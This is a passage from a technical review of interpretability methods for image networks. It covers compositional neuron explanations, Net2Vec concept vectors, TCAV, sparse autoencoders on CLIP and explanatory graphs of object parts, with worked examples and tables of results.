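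The method is most useful where suitable human masks don't exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on a network that identifies bird species. Probing this network with ADE20K's human-labelled photographs matched some units to "pool table" and "car", which don't help explain how it recognises birds. When they used bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts instead, the mean IoU for the highest activations rose from 0.052 to 0.077.

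La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the open-vocabulary formulas scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, while those from ADE20K scored 1.51. Formulas from a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday categories scored 2.59 for relevance, but they scored highest for whether the concepts appeared in the active regions, at 3.83 compared with 3.32 for the open-vocabulary formulas. That model's labels included "bird", which is accurate for a picture of a bird but doesn't help tell species apart.

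Users can look at a unit's images, add a missing word and run the search again. La Rosa and Gilpin did this for a unit that seemed to respond to shop windows but whose formula was about trade names and brands, and the new words raised its IoU. They point out that an unsuitable word does no harm, because the search drops it if it doesn't improve the fit. That protects against plainly wrong words, but each new word is another chance to fit the same photographs by accident. Patterns are also difficult to add because segmentation models deal mainly with objects, so adding "vertical rails" might not produce usable masks.

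### No sense of position

None of these formulas can express where one thing lies in relation to another. AND applies to each pixel separately, so "lamp AND table" selects only pixels that carry both labels. A lamp and a table occupy different pixels, so a unit that responds to a lamp standing on a table would score almost zero on that formula. "Lamp OR table" would score better but would also cover lamps in hallways. Scene labels help a little because they cover the whole image. The formula for one of Mu and Andreas's units includes "dining room AND table", which selects tables in dining rooms but doesn't specify which part of the table or what is next to it.

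Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work. La Rosa and Gilpin cite a 2022 extension that handles relative position, but their own two methods use only AND, OR and AND NOT. Explanatory graphs instead split a unit's responses into part patterns and record how these are spatially arranged.

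## Concepts spread over several units

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, and Broden has 1,197 concepts. If the layer represents more than 256 of these concepts, they can't each have their own unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used this counting argument in *Net2Vec* to conclude that networks must represent at least some concepts with combinations of units.

Polysemantic units still require joint coding. If one unit fires on both dogs and horses, the layers above can tell the two animals apart only if another unit responds differently to them, so recognising a dog takes at least two units. The argument's weak point is that nobody knows how many concepts a layer represents. An ImageNet classifier may not need many of Broden's concepts and could represent others in a different layer. Counting concepts and units makes some joint coding likely but doesn't show how much there is.

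### One weight per unit

To measure it, Fong and Vedaldi took the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines and compared two ways of marking each one, mostly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The first uses the single unit whose mask fits best, with network dissection's threshold at the top 0.5 per cent of activations. The second uses every unit in the layer and learns one weight $w_k$ for each:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

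The term $\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]$ is 1 at positions where unit $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The program marks a position as showing the concept if that number is above 0.5, which happens when the sum is positive. The weights form the concept vector. A vector with a single 1 and the rest zeros gives the same mask as that one unit.

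In a made-up example, the concept "dog" combines one unit for animal heads (weight 2), one for fur (weight 1) and one for cats (weight −4).

| Region | Pixels | Active units | Weighted sum | Sigmoid | Marked as dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 30 | heads, fur | 3 | 0.95 | yes |
| Dog's body | 60 | fur | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| Dog's tail | 10 | none | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| Cat's head | 20 | heads, fur, cats | −1 | 0.27 | no |
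| Cat's body | 30 | fur, cats | −3 | 0.05 | no |
| Rug | 20 | fur | 1 | 0.73 | yes |

The combined mask covers 110 pixels, 90 of them on the dog, for an IoU of 90/120 = 0.75. On its own, the fur unit also covers the cat and scores 90/170 = 0.53, and the heads unit scores 30/120 = 0.25. The cat unit never fires on dogs, but it improves the combined mask because its negative weight removes the cat.

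The formula has no constant term, so if a unit has a positive weight, the program marks every position where that unit fires alone. No choice of weights could make it mark only the positions where the heads and fur units fire together.

Training adjusts the weights until the mask resembles the human outlines. Errors on the concept's pixels count more when the concept is small. For a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels, each of its pixels counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. Fong and Vedaldi chose both the weights and the best single unit on training images and calculated IoU on separate validation images. They used only images that contain the concept, so activations in images without it did not lower either method's score.

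A second task was to tell whether an image contains the concept at all. It covers 1,189 concepts, including scenes and textures, and takes each unit's average activation $\bar A_k$ without a threshold:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k\,\bar A_k(x)\Big)$$

This formula does include a learned constant, $b$. Half of the test images contain the concept, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

### How many units a concept needs

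Combinations did better than single units on average in both tasks, starting from the first layer. For some colours they scored up to four times as high. To find out how many units matter, Fong and Vedaldi kept only those with the largest weights, positive or negative, and learned new weights for them. In the last convolutional layer, segmentation was best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the second task, accuracy on scenes was close to its best with about 15 units, and accuracy on most categories stopped improving by 50 units.

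The figure for colours probably reflects the size of the masks more than how the network represents colour. Each unit is active on 0.5 per cent of positions, and a colour covers about 9 per cent of Broden's pixels on average, so covering it would take 18 units even if they fired only on that colour and never in the same place. The same effect must account for some of the gain on large objects. It can't explain the gains in the second task, which doesn't use thresholds, so those gains are stronger evidence for joint coding.

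The low figures for parts and materials are also uncertain. Segmentation scores for these categories fell when more units were available, even though training could have given the extra units a weight of zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the fall to unstable training. Eight units may therefore be the most this procedure could use well, and other units may also carry information.

A combination was not better for every concept:

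| Concepts for which the combination matched or beat the best unit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Telling whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi report a failure rate of around 10 per cent, but the rate is nearly a quarter for segmentation in the fifth layer. Most failures involved concepts with few training images or objects that fill less than 1 per cent of a picture. Of the 133 failures in the second task, 103 involved concepts shown in at most 20 training images. Since a single unit is a special case of a combination, these failures are better evidence of too little data than of concepts represented by one unit.

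The single-unit results also looked worse on ordinary images than on the most activating ones. The best unit for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many pictures of dogs, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. When Fong and Vedaldi picked examples across the range of non-zero scores, the combined masks for "dog" and "airplane" were mostly recognisable even at low scores, while the single-unit masks were recognisable only at higher ones.

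In other networks trained with labels, combinations of units improved on single units by a factor of two to four. In self-supervised networks, the factor was five to six. This fits the earlier finding that self-supervised networks have fewer object detectors, and suggests that these networks represent objects across more units instead of failing to represent them.

### Shared units and related concepts

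A single unit can also serve several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that about 15 per cent of first-layer units were the best unit for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in the second task. Some sharing was inevitable, because this AlexNet has so few first-layer units that each was the best for an average of 10.7 concepts in segmentation and 18.6 in the second task. The best unit for a concept can also detect it poorly. Unit 66 in the fifth layer is a clearer case of sharing. It works for "sheep", "horse" and "cow" and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, for which Broden has no label.

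From the third layer on, units with a high IoU for a concept also tended to get a large positive weight for that concept, and this correlation was statistically significant for about 80 per cent of concepts. A unit that network dissection labels with a concept is therefore often one of the main contributors to that concept, but the label leaves out the other contributors.

Fong and Vedaldi also compared concept vectors with each other by cosine similarity. In segmentation, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). In classification, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). The results differ because marking a dog's pixels requires information about what dogs look like, while a classifier that only reports whether a muzzle is present can do well by detecting dogs. The vector for "bedroom" had a similarity of 0.90 with "headboard", so a high score for "headboard"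 may come largely from detecting the rest of the bedroom.

They also tried adding and subtracting vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", and "tree" minus "wood" came closest to "plant". These results are suggestive, but the similarities are low, at 0.17 and 0.36. Among 682 random vectors with 256 entries, the best match would have a similarity of about 0.2 by chance. The first example is still interesting because the top match was "sky" rather than an unrelated concept, but a handful of chosen examples can't show how often the top match makes sense.

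### Fitted mixtures and random ones

These findings are compatible with the rotation test, in which random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. Net2Vec instead fits the weights of each mixture to human labels for a concept. A mixture fitted to "dog" can therefore detect dogs better than a single unit does, even if that unit detects them better than almost any random mixture.

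The second task even gives the same result for combinations whether or not anyone rotates the layer. If $a$ is the list of average activations, $w$ the concept vector and $Q$ the rotation, then

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qa)=w\cdot a$$

For every concept vector in the original layer, the rotated layer has one that produces exactly the same outputs. Success with combinations of units therefore can't show whether the individual units are special. Nor does the rotation test establish whether single units are enough to represent a concept.

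Neither result proves that the network uses a fitted mixture. A good concept vector shows that the layer contains enough information to predict the concept, but the prediction may depend on other things that appear with the concept, as with headboards and bedrooms. The vector also depends on the images used to fit it, since Ramaswamy and colleagues got nearly unrelated vectors for the same concept from two datasets.

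Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same year as Net2Vec, connects a vector to the network's predictions. It trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for examples of a concept, such as stripes, from those for other images. The classifier's weights give a direction $v$. TCAV then asks how the score $h$ for a class such as "zebra" would change if the activations $a$ moved slightly in that direction:

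$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive. If a small step towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. This tests whether the network uses a concept more directly than anything in Net2Vec does, but it counts only the direction of the effect, not its size. It also measures sensitivity to a step that real images may never produce.

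### From one vector to many

Both methods give each concept one vector. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, argue that this can hide differences within a concept. A network might represent nearby and distant cars differently, and a vector fitted to all cars would average the two. Mikriukov et al. found that training on as few as 50 to 100 images averaged out the smaller groups within a concept.

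Their alternative fits a separate vector to each image, using only that image and the outline of the concept in it. Because the vector distinguishes, for example, a particular cat from a particular sofa, it also contains some information about the background. The researchers then group similar vectors. They applied the method to 3,212 outlines of 19 kinds of object in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using three CNNs and three networks with transformer parts.

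In the two networks trained to locate objects, the vectors for "car" formed three groups, for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four image classifiers had only the near and middle-distance groups, perhaps because ImageNet mostly shows objects close up. The vectors for different concepts also overlapped. Those for "truck" overlapped with those for "car" and "bus", partly because annotators had given some vehicles more than one label and partly because "truck" includes vans, pickups and articulated lorries. Across all the tests, more than 20 per cent of the vectors' immediate neighbours belonged to a different concept.

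The team also compared single units with combinations of units in these newer networks. The figures are average IoU scores in the last layer the team examined. They are much higher than the scores in network dissection because every image contains the concept.

| Network | Type | Best single unit | 16 units | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | CNN | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV3 | CNN | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
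| EfficientNet | CNN | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| DETR | transformer | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| ViT | transformer | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | transformer | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

In every network, all units together scored more than twice as high as the best single unit. Sixteen units scored well below the full set, although about sixteen had worked best for objects in AlexNet. The newer networks may spread objects over more units, but the two studies also used different procedures. Fong and Vedaldi learned new weights for the units they kept, while Mikriukov and colleagues kept the weights learned for the full set and set the rest to zero. Those weights may not be the best ones for a smaller set.

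The vectors fitted to one image scored even higher in most cases, but they were tested on the same image that had supplied the outline. Averages over groups of similar vectors are a better test of whether the groups are useful. These averages scored slightly higher than Net2Vec in the three CNNs (0.55 against 0.50 in YOLOv5) and lower in the three transformers when the best-matching group was used for each image. Choosing the best match gives the groups an advantage over a single vector.

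### More directions than units

Fong and Vedaldi's counting argument does not establish how many concepts a layer can represent with combinations of units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, even though the directions overlap. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) distinguishes superposition, which is a property of a whole layer, from polysemanticity, which is a property of a single unit.

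Suppose a layer with only two numbers has to represent three features. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad d_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

A feature's reading is the dot product of the layer's two numbers with the feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. If only the first feature is present, the layer holds $d_1$ and the three readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both are weaker but still recognisable. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. The first number alone doesn't distinguish the second feature from the third, because it is −½ for both.

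The scheme works only if few features are present at once. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) describes this sparsity as the proposed reason superposition is useful. Photographs plausibly meet the condition, since they rarely combine unrelated things such as a pool table, an igloo and a cow. Adding units also makes room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) cites a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss for this.

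The main early evidence came from a small artificial network. As *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained it on data whose true features they knew, and it represented several features in overlapping directions. The hypothesis is harder to test for image classifiers because nobody knows the true features. Net2Vec's 682 concept vectors have to overlap in a layer of 256 units, but "dog" and "cat" would have similar vectors in any sensible network, so overlap alone doesn't show that the layer has too few units to represent its features separately.

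### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A sparse autoencoder searches for a layer's directions without concept labels. It is a small network that takes the layer's activations $v$, converts them into a list $z$ that is usually longer, and rebuilds $v$ from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z+b$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

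ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the constants $b$ to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction in the layer. The TopK variant enforces sparsity directly by keeping only the largest entries.

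Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image model, a transformer. They scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. They measured similarity with a second image model, DINOv2. The best original CLIP neurons scored 0.01 in every layer they tested. The best latents scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

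In 1,000 comparisons of two sets of images, people judged the higher-scoring set more focused 79 per cent of the time. Agreement with the score was 55.7 per cent when the two sets' scores were nearly equal and 93.5 per cent when they were furthest apart.

These figures describe only the highest-scoring latents, and a wider autoencoder has more chances to produce an extreme one. A latent that fired on just two almost identical photographs would score close to 1. The score also puts the original neurons at a disadvantage because it rescales each neuron's activations using their minimum and maximum. A neuron that is rarely near its minimum therefore gives weight to almost every pair of images, however well its strongest responses match. Some of the large gap must therefore reflect sparsity itself. Scores also improved without any extra latents, which shows that clearer latents are possible without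 more directions than dimensions, so finding them doesn't confirm superposition.

In a different comparison, Bouanani and colleagues (2026) ran their test with generated pictures on both latents and CNN units, and the results were less uniform. With CSP's labels and no suggested additions to the word list, latents from a TopK autoencoder averaged 57.2 per cent of their highest activation. Latents from an ordinary sparse autoencoder averaged 34.7 per cent, about the same as the ResNet units. Both autoencoders used the same layer of a CLIP model, so the difference between them must come from their design and training. The comparison with ResNet is looser because the underlying networks differ.

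Pach and colleagues also showed that latents can affect the behaviour of LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. By changing one latent in the image model, they could make a concept appear in LLaVA's answers or disappear from them, without altering the language model. This is stronger evidence than a set of similar pictures, though such an intervention can push activations outside their normal range.

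Autoencoder latents still need labels. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that an autoencoder can have over 100,000 latents, far too many to name by hand. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes giving the image model a blank white picture, activating one latent and asking the attached language model what it sees. This requires no activating photographs, so the label can't mistakenly name something else in them, such as a spider when the latent detects its web.

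Most of this work concerns transformers. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 application to deep CNNs, but argues that an autoencoder's two layers limit how well it can turn dense activations into a few sparse ones. It instead builds sparsity into a CNN from the start.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Net2Vec's segmentation computes a weighted sum of the units at each position separately. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a 1 × 1 convolution, a filter that covers a single cell. Suppose one unit fires on a giraffe's head and another on its neck, in the cell below. If both weights are positive, the combined mask covers the head and the neck. If the neck were above the head, the units would fire in swapped cells and the mask would still cover both parts, so the formula does not favor the normal arrangement.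 The second task averages each map and therefore ignores position.

A unit's receptive field may span both a giraffe's head and its neck, so a single unit could respond only to a head on top of a neck. A concept vector can give that unit a large weight but can't show which arrangement makes it fire. TCAV's classifier can assign a separate weight to each position in each activation map, which makes 43,264 weights for 256 maps of 13 × 13 cells. But each weight applies to a fixed place in the image, so different weights apply if the giraffe is further to the left. Most of Pach and colleagues' autoencoders use one summary vector for the whole image, with no separate positions.

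A 3 × 3 filter could replace the 1 × 1 filter, with a positive weight for the head unit in the upper cell and for the neck unit in the lower cell. That would favour a head above a neck, but only at one distance from the camera. When the giraffe comes closer, its head and neck move several cells apart, and the filter no longer lines up with them.

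## Explanatory graphs of object parts

*Interpreting CNN Knowledge via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that records where each object part usually lies relative to others. Unlike a filter with fixed spacing, it tolerates some variation from picture to picture. It also lets one unit have several meanings, one for each part the unit responds to.

They complained that a unit may fire on both the head and the neck of a horse, while network dissection gives it at most one label. They also objected, as La Rosa and colleagues later did, to the method's use of only the strongest activations, which could leave out the unit's weaker responses to heads. Net2Vec's single weight per unit doesn't separate the two parts either, because it treats all the peaks in the unit's map alike.

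Zhang and colleagues split each unit's activation map into part patterns, which are recurring peaks that tend to fall on the same object part across images. These patterns are the nodes of an explanatory graph, which has one layer for each convolutional layer studied. An edge joins two patterns in adjacent layers if they tend to appear together and keep roughly the same distance and direction from each other.

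### Telling parts from noise

In a photograph of a horse in a field, a unit's map might have one peak on the muzzle, another on the neck and a third on a fence post. The parts aren't labelled, so the program needs another way to discard the fence post. Zhang and colleagues assume that if a peak lies on a real part, other units will respond to neighbouring parts, and that these responses will keep a stable arrangement from image to image. This distinguishes the muzzle, which is always near the front of the horse's head, from the fence post, which can be anywhere.

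The program starts at the highest layer, where patterns tend to cover large parts that are easy to tell apart. It then moves down a layer and looks for peaks that hold a steady position relative to the patterns it has just found. Patterns in the lower layers cover smaller, simpler shapes, such as edges, which are hard to identify on their own. An edge that always lies just below a horse's eye, however, is probably part of its face.

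### Activations as counts

The model treats an activation as a number of separate events at one place, so an activation of 3 counts as three events. For an activation position $x$ with normalised activation $f_x$, the count is

$$F(x)=\beta\max(f_x,0)$$

where Zhang and colleagues set the constant $\beta$ to 1. Every positive activation therefore contributes in proportion to its size, with no threshold.

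The program then tries to account for where these events occur. It gives a unit $N$ patterns and a noise component, each with the same prior probability, and the probability of the whole map is

$$P(\text{map})=\prod_x\Big[\sum_V \frac{1}{N+1}\,P(p_x\mid V)\Big]^{F(x)}$$

Here $p_x$ is the location of position $x$ in the image, measured in pixels so that locations from layers with coarse and fine grids are comparable. The sum runs over the unit's patterns and the noise component. Such a model is called a mixture because each event could have come from any of several sources.

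A pattern $V$ makes some locations more likely than others. It has a usual location $\mu_V$ and a set $E_V$ of $M$ related patterns in the layer above. Write $\mu_U$ for the usual location of an upper pattern $U$, and $p_U$ for the place where the program found it in the current image. If $U$ has moved from its usual location, $V$ should have moved by the same amount:

$$P(p_x\mid V)=\gamma\prod_{U\in E_V}\mathcal N\big(p_x\mid \mu_V-\mu_U+p_U,\ \sigma_U^2\big)^{1/M}$$

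The symbol $\mathcal N$ stands for the Gaussian, or bell curve, which is highest at the expected location and falls off with distance. The rate of falloff depends on the variance $\sigma_U^2$, which the program can estimate from the images. The constant $\gamma$ makes the probabilities add up to roughly 1. The noise component has the same value everywhere, $\gamma\tau$ with $\tau=0.1$, so it accounts for most of the activation in places where no pattern is expected, such as the fence post.

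Zhang and colleagues gave each pattern 15 upper neighbours ($M=15$). Together, the neighbours predict that the pattern will be at

$$\mu_V+\frac{\sum_U (p_U-\mu_U)/\sigma_U^2}{\sum_U 1/\sigma_U^2}$$

The predicted position is the pattern's usual location plus the average movement of its neighbours, with more weight on neighbours whose positions predict it more precisely. Because of the exponent $1/M$, adding neighbours doesn't narrow the predicted range. If the predictions from all 15 neighbours have a standard deviation of 10 pixels, so does the combined prediction. Having many neighbours helps because one misplaced neighbour then has little effect on the result.

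### Choosing between two peaks

Suppose that an upper pattern usually falls on a horse's head at (100, 60), where the first number counts pixels from the left and the second counts pixels from the top. A lower pattern for the muzzle usually falls at (90, 80). In a new picture, the program finds the head pattern at (110, 70), which is 10 pixels further right and 10 further down than usual. It therefore expects the muzzle at

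$$(90,80)-(100,60)+(110,70)=(100,90)$$

The unit's map has two peaks in this picture, a weak one on the muzzle and a strong one on the neck. The program scores each peak for the muzzle pattern by multiplying its activation by the probability of its location, $S_V(x)=F(x)\,P(p_x\mid V)$. With one neighbour and a standard deviation of 10 pixels, a peak at distance $d$ from the expected location has a Gaussian value proportional to $e^{-d^2/200}$.

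| Peak | Location | Activation | Distance from (100, 90) | Relative Gaussian value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | (103, 94) | 2 | 5 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Neck | (116, 102) | 6 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.8 |

The muzzle peak has the higher score, although its activation is only a third as large as the neck peak's. The neck peak would need an activation of more than 13 to score higher. A method that kept only the unit's strongest response would have chosen the neck. The unit can have another pattern, with an expected location near (115, 100), that would match the neck peak. One unit can therefore have separate patterns for the muzzle and the neck.

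If a second upper neighbour with the same variance had moved by (14, 6), the average movement would be (12, 8) and the expected location (102, 88). The formula accounts only for shifts. It does not increase the distance between parts when the animal is closer, or reverse their order when it faces the other way. In a mirror image of this horse, the muzzle would be 10 pixels to the right of the head pattern instead of 10 to the left, which is 20 pixels from its expected location and as far off as the neck peak. Horses facing left would probably need different patterns from horses facing right.

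### Learning from the top down

The program learns each pattern's usual location and chooses its upper neighbours using expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting mixtures. The procedure alternates between dividing the data among the sources and adjusting each source to fit its share.

Suppose a position has an activation of 6, and the neck pattern is four times as probable there as either the muzzle pattern or noise. The neck pattern then gets a share of 4, and the other two get 1 each. After dividing up the activation at every position in every image, the program moves each pattern's usual location towards the activations in its share, allowing for how far the upper patterns have moved. In the worked example, the muzzle peak is at (103, 94). Subtracting the movement of (10, 10) gives (93, 84), so this image pulls the muzzle's usual location from (90, 80) towards (93, 84).

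In each round, the program also rechooses each pattern's 15 upper patterns, using a greedy search for those that make the observed maps most probable. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 rounds for each layer before moving to the one below. The usual locations start at random, and this kind of procedure can reach different solutions from different starting points, so a second run might divide a unit's responses differently.

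The top layer has no patterns above it, so the program uses a dummy neighbour that never moves, and each pattern's expected location is a fixed point in the picture. This works because Zhang and colleagues crop the photographs to a box around the animal, which makes animals similar in size and position, whereas a horse's head has no usual location in a photograph of a whole field.

Explanatory graphs have been built for VGG-16, for ResNets with 50 and 152 layers, and for the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that compresses pictures and generates new ones. The VGG-16 graph covers the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth convolutional layers, with 40 patterns per unit in the lower two and 20 in the upper two. Each layer has 512 units, so the graph has 61,440 patterns. Every pattern below the top layer has 15 edges, which makes about 768,000 edges in total. The full graph is too large to read,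 and the published drawing shows 1 per cent of the patterns with 10 per cent of their edges.

### Do patterns stay on one part?

Patterns have no labels when training ends. To see what each one responds to, Zhang and colleagues cut out a 70-by-70-pixel square around its location in the images where it scored highest. They also set all activations to zero except those at the locations of the top-scoring 10 per cent of patterns, and used another network to reconstruct the picture from the remaining activations. The reconstructions kept the animal's main features and lost most of the background and fine detail. This fits the claim that patterns represent parts, but cropping the images around the animal also favours this result, because the animal fills most of the picture and the background has no stable layout.

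The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) compares the graph to a dictionary because each picture triggers only a small subset of the patterns. Deciding which ones it triggers requires a cut-off, because the scoring rule finds a best location for every pattern in every picture. When a picture doesn't show the part, only a low score indicates this. Zhang and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of patterns for the reconstructions and the top half for maps of where the patterns lie. The rule can also match two patterns of the same unit to the same peak.

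For a more systematic check, people rated patterns from the graph's second layer. For each pattern, raters saw the highest-scoring images that together made up 30 per cent of the pattern's total score over all images. They counted how many showed the same object part, and the pattern's purity was that number as a share of the images shown. If 17 of 20 images showed a beak, for example, the purity would be 0.85. Raters also judged the unsplit units in two ways, by all the activations in a map and by its highest peak. The patterns were purer than the units under either method.

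The selection of patterns somewhat favoured the graph. Zhang and colleagues averaged over all the units in the layer, but over only the same number of patterns, choosing those with the highest total scores. In VGG-16's second graph layer, which has 40 patterns per unit, they used one pattern in 40. High-scoring patterns could well be clearer than the rest. The ratings also covered only the strongest matches, so they do not show how a pattern behaves in the images that supply the other 70 per cent of its score.

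Zhang and colleagues devised a second measure, location instability, that needs no raters. If a pattern always falls on a bird's beak, its distance from the bird's head should hardly change between pictures. They used photographs of birds from CUB200-2011, in which people had marked points on the head, back and tail. They measured the distance from the pattern to each point, divided it by the diagonal of the image, and averaged the three standard deviations:

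$$\text{instability}=\frac{1}{3}\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d_{\text{head}})}+\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d_{\text{back}})}+\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d_{\text{tail}})}\Big)$$

Suppose a pattern's distances from the head are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 in three pictures. Their standard deviation is 0.016. If the pattern is instead on the tail in the second picture, and the distances are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.10, the standard deviation rises to 0.24.

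| Location instability (lower is better) | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VAE-GAN encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest peak of a unit | 0.1398 | 0.1328 | 0.1346 | 0.1944 |
| Pattern in the explanatory graph | 0.0638 | 0.0848 | 0.0858 | 0.1066 |

In a picture 224 pixels square, the usual input size for VGG-16, 0.0638 is about 20 pixels and 0.1398 is about 44. Splitting the units reduced instability by 54 per cent in VGG-16 and by 36 per cent in the two ResNets. Two earlier methods of finding recurring parts also did worse than the graph. One, which finds distinctive image patches, scored 0.1341, and the other, which selects parts from a CNN, scored 0.2291.

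Some of this improvement is built into the method, because the model penalises a pattern for being far from its expected location, while a unit's highest peak can be anywhere in the map. A useful comparison would have been a detector that ignores the activations and always chooses the same point in the cropped picture. Its distances from the head, back and tail would vary only with the birds' shape and pose, so its instability might also be fairly low. Zhang and colleagues didn't include such a detector, so their figures don't separate the benefit of finding real parts from that of restricting the location.

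They also measured instability for 500 patterns and 500 units, using the 20 images where each scored highest. Five hundred is less than 1 per cent of the patterns in the VGG-16 graph but about a quarter of the units in the layers it covers, so the selection was much stricter for the patterns. A perfect score would not prove that a pattern marks a part, because a pattern that always fell on the sky just above a bird's back would be equally stable.

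### Attaching names to patterns

To use the graph for finding a named part, such as a head, Zhang and colleagues add an And-Or graph. This is a hierarchy in which an OR node chooses one of several alternatives and an AND node combines several components. They had introduced this way of finding parts in 2017, and it has four levels:

| Level | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Named part, such as "head" | OR | chooses the template with the highest score |
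| Template, such as a head seen from one side | AND | combines the evidence of many part patterns |
| Part pattern from the explanatory graph | OR | chooses the best location in its unit's map |
| Activation position | end point | supplies the activation |

A person marks the head in one image for each template, and Zhang and colleagues used three templates per animal. To favour high-scoring patterns fairly near the head, the program multiplies each pattern's score in the marked image by a Gaussian centred on the head, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the image's width. It adds the $K$ patterns with the highest results to the template and records the offset from each one to the head.

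In a new image, each pattern votes for where the head should be. If a pattern was at (100, 90) and the head at (120, 50) in the marked image, the offset is (20, −40). When the program later finds the pattern at (110, 95), the pattern votes for (130, 55). If a second pattern votes for (126, 61), the average is (128, 58). The template's location is the average of all the votes, and its score is the sum of its patterns' scores:

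$$S_T=\sum_{V\in T}S_V,\qquad p_T=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{V\in T}\big(p_V+\Delta_{V,T}\big)$$

Here $T$ is a template, $S_V$ is the highest score of pattern $V$ in the new image, and $\Delta_{V,T}$ is its offset. The program outputs the location from the template with the highest score.

The word "head" therefore belongs to a large group of patterns, not just one. Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 10 per cent of the patterns in the graph for birds (6,144 for VGG-16) and 40 per cent for the Pascal animals (24,576). Many of these patterns can't be on the head itself. A pattern on a bird's breast can still help locate the head if the offset between them is steady. So accurate localisation is good evidence that the patterns keep a stable arrangement, but weaker evidence that each has one clear meaning.

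### Finding heads from three examples

The tests covered 37 animal categories from three datasets: birds from CUB200-2011, six animals from Pascal VOC and 30 from a subset of ImageNet with marked animal parts. Zhang and colleagues chose animals because their parts move and bend, which makes them hard to locate. Every method received the same three marked heads and the same boxes around whole animals. The score is the normalised distance between the predicted and true locations.

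| Method | Birds | Pascal VOC, average of 6 animals | ImageNet, average of 30 animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph with And-Or graph | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| And-Or graph with patterns chosen using part labels | 0.092 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| Selected CNN units (CNN-PDD) | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Linear classifier on CNN features of image patches | 0.312 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Fast R-CNN, trained on animals and then on heads | 0.413 | 0.303 | 0.246 |

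In the main comparison, the explanatory graph scored 0.0862 on birds, where lower is better, and the next best method scored 0.2333. The most informative result comes from a separate comparison with Zhang and colleagues' own 2017 method, which used part labels to choose its patterns from the CNN. That method scored 0.0915 on birds, so most of the lead over the other methods must come from something the two approaches share, probably the votes of many activation peaks. The explanatory graph's own contribution was finding equally useful patterns without the part labels.

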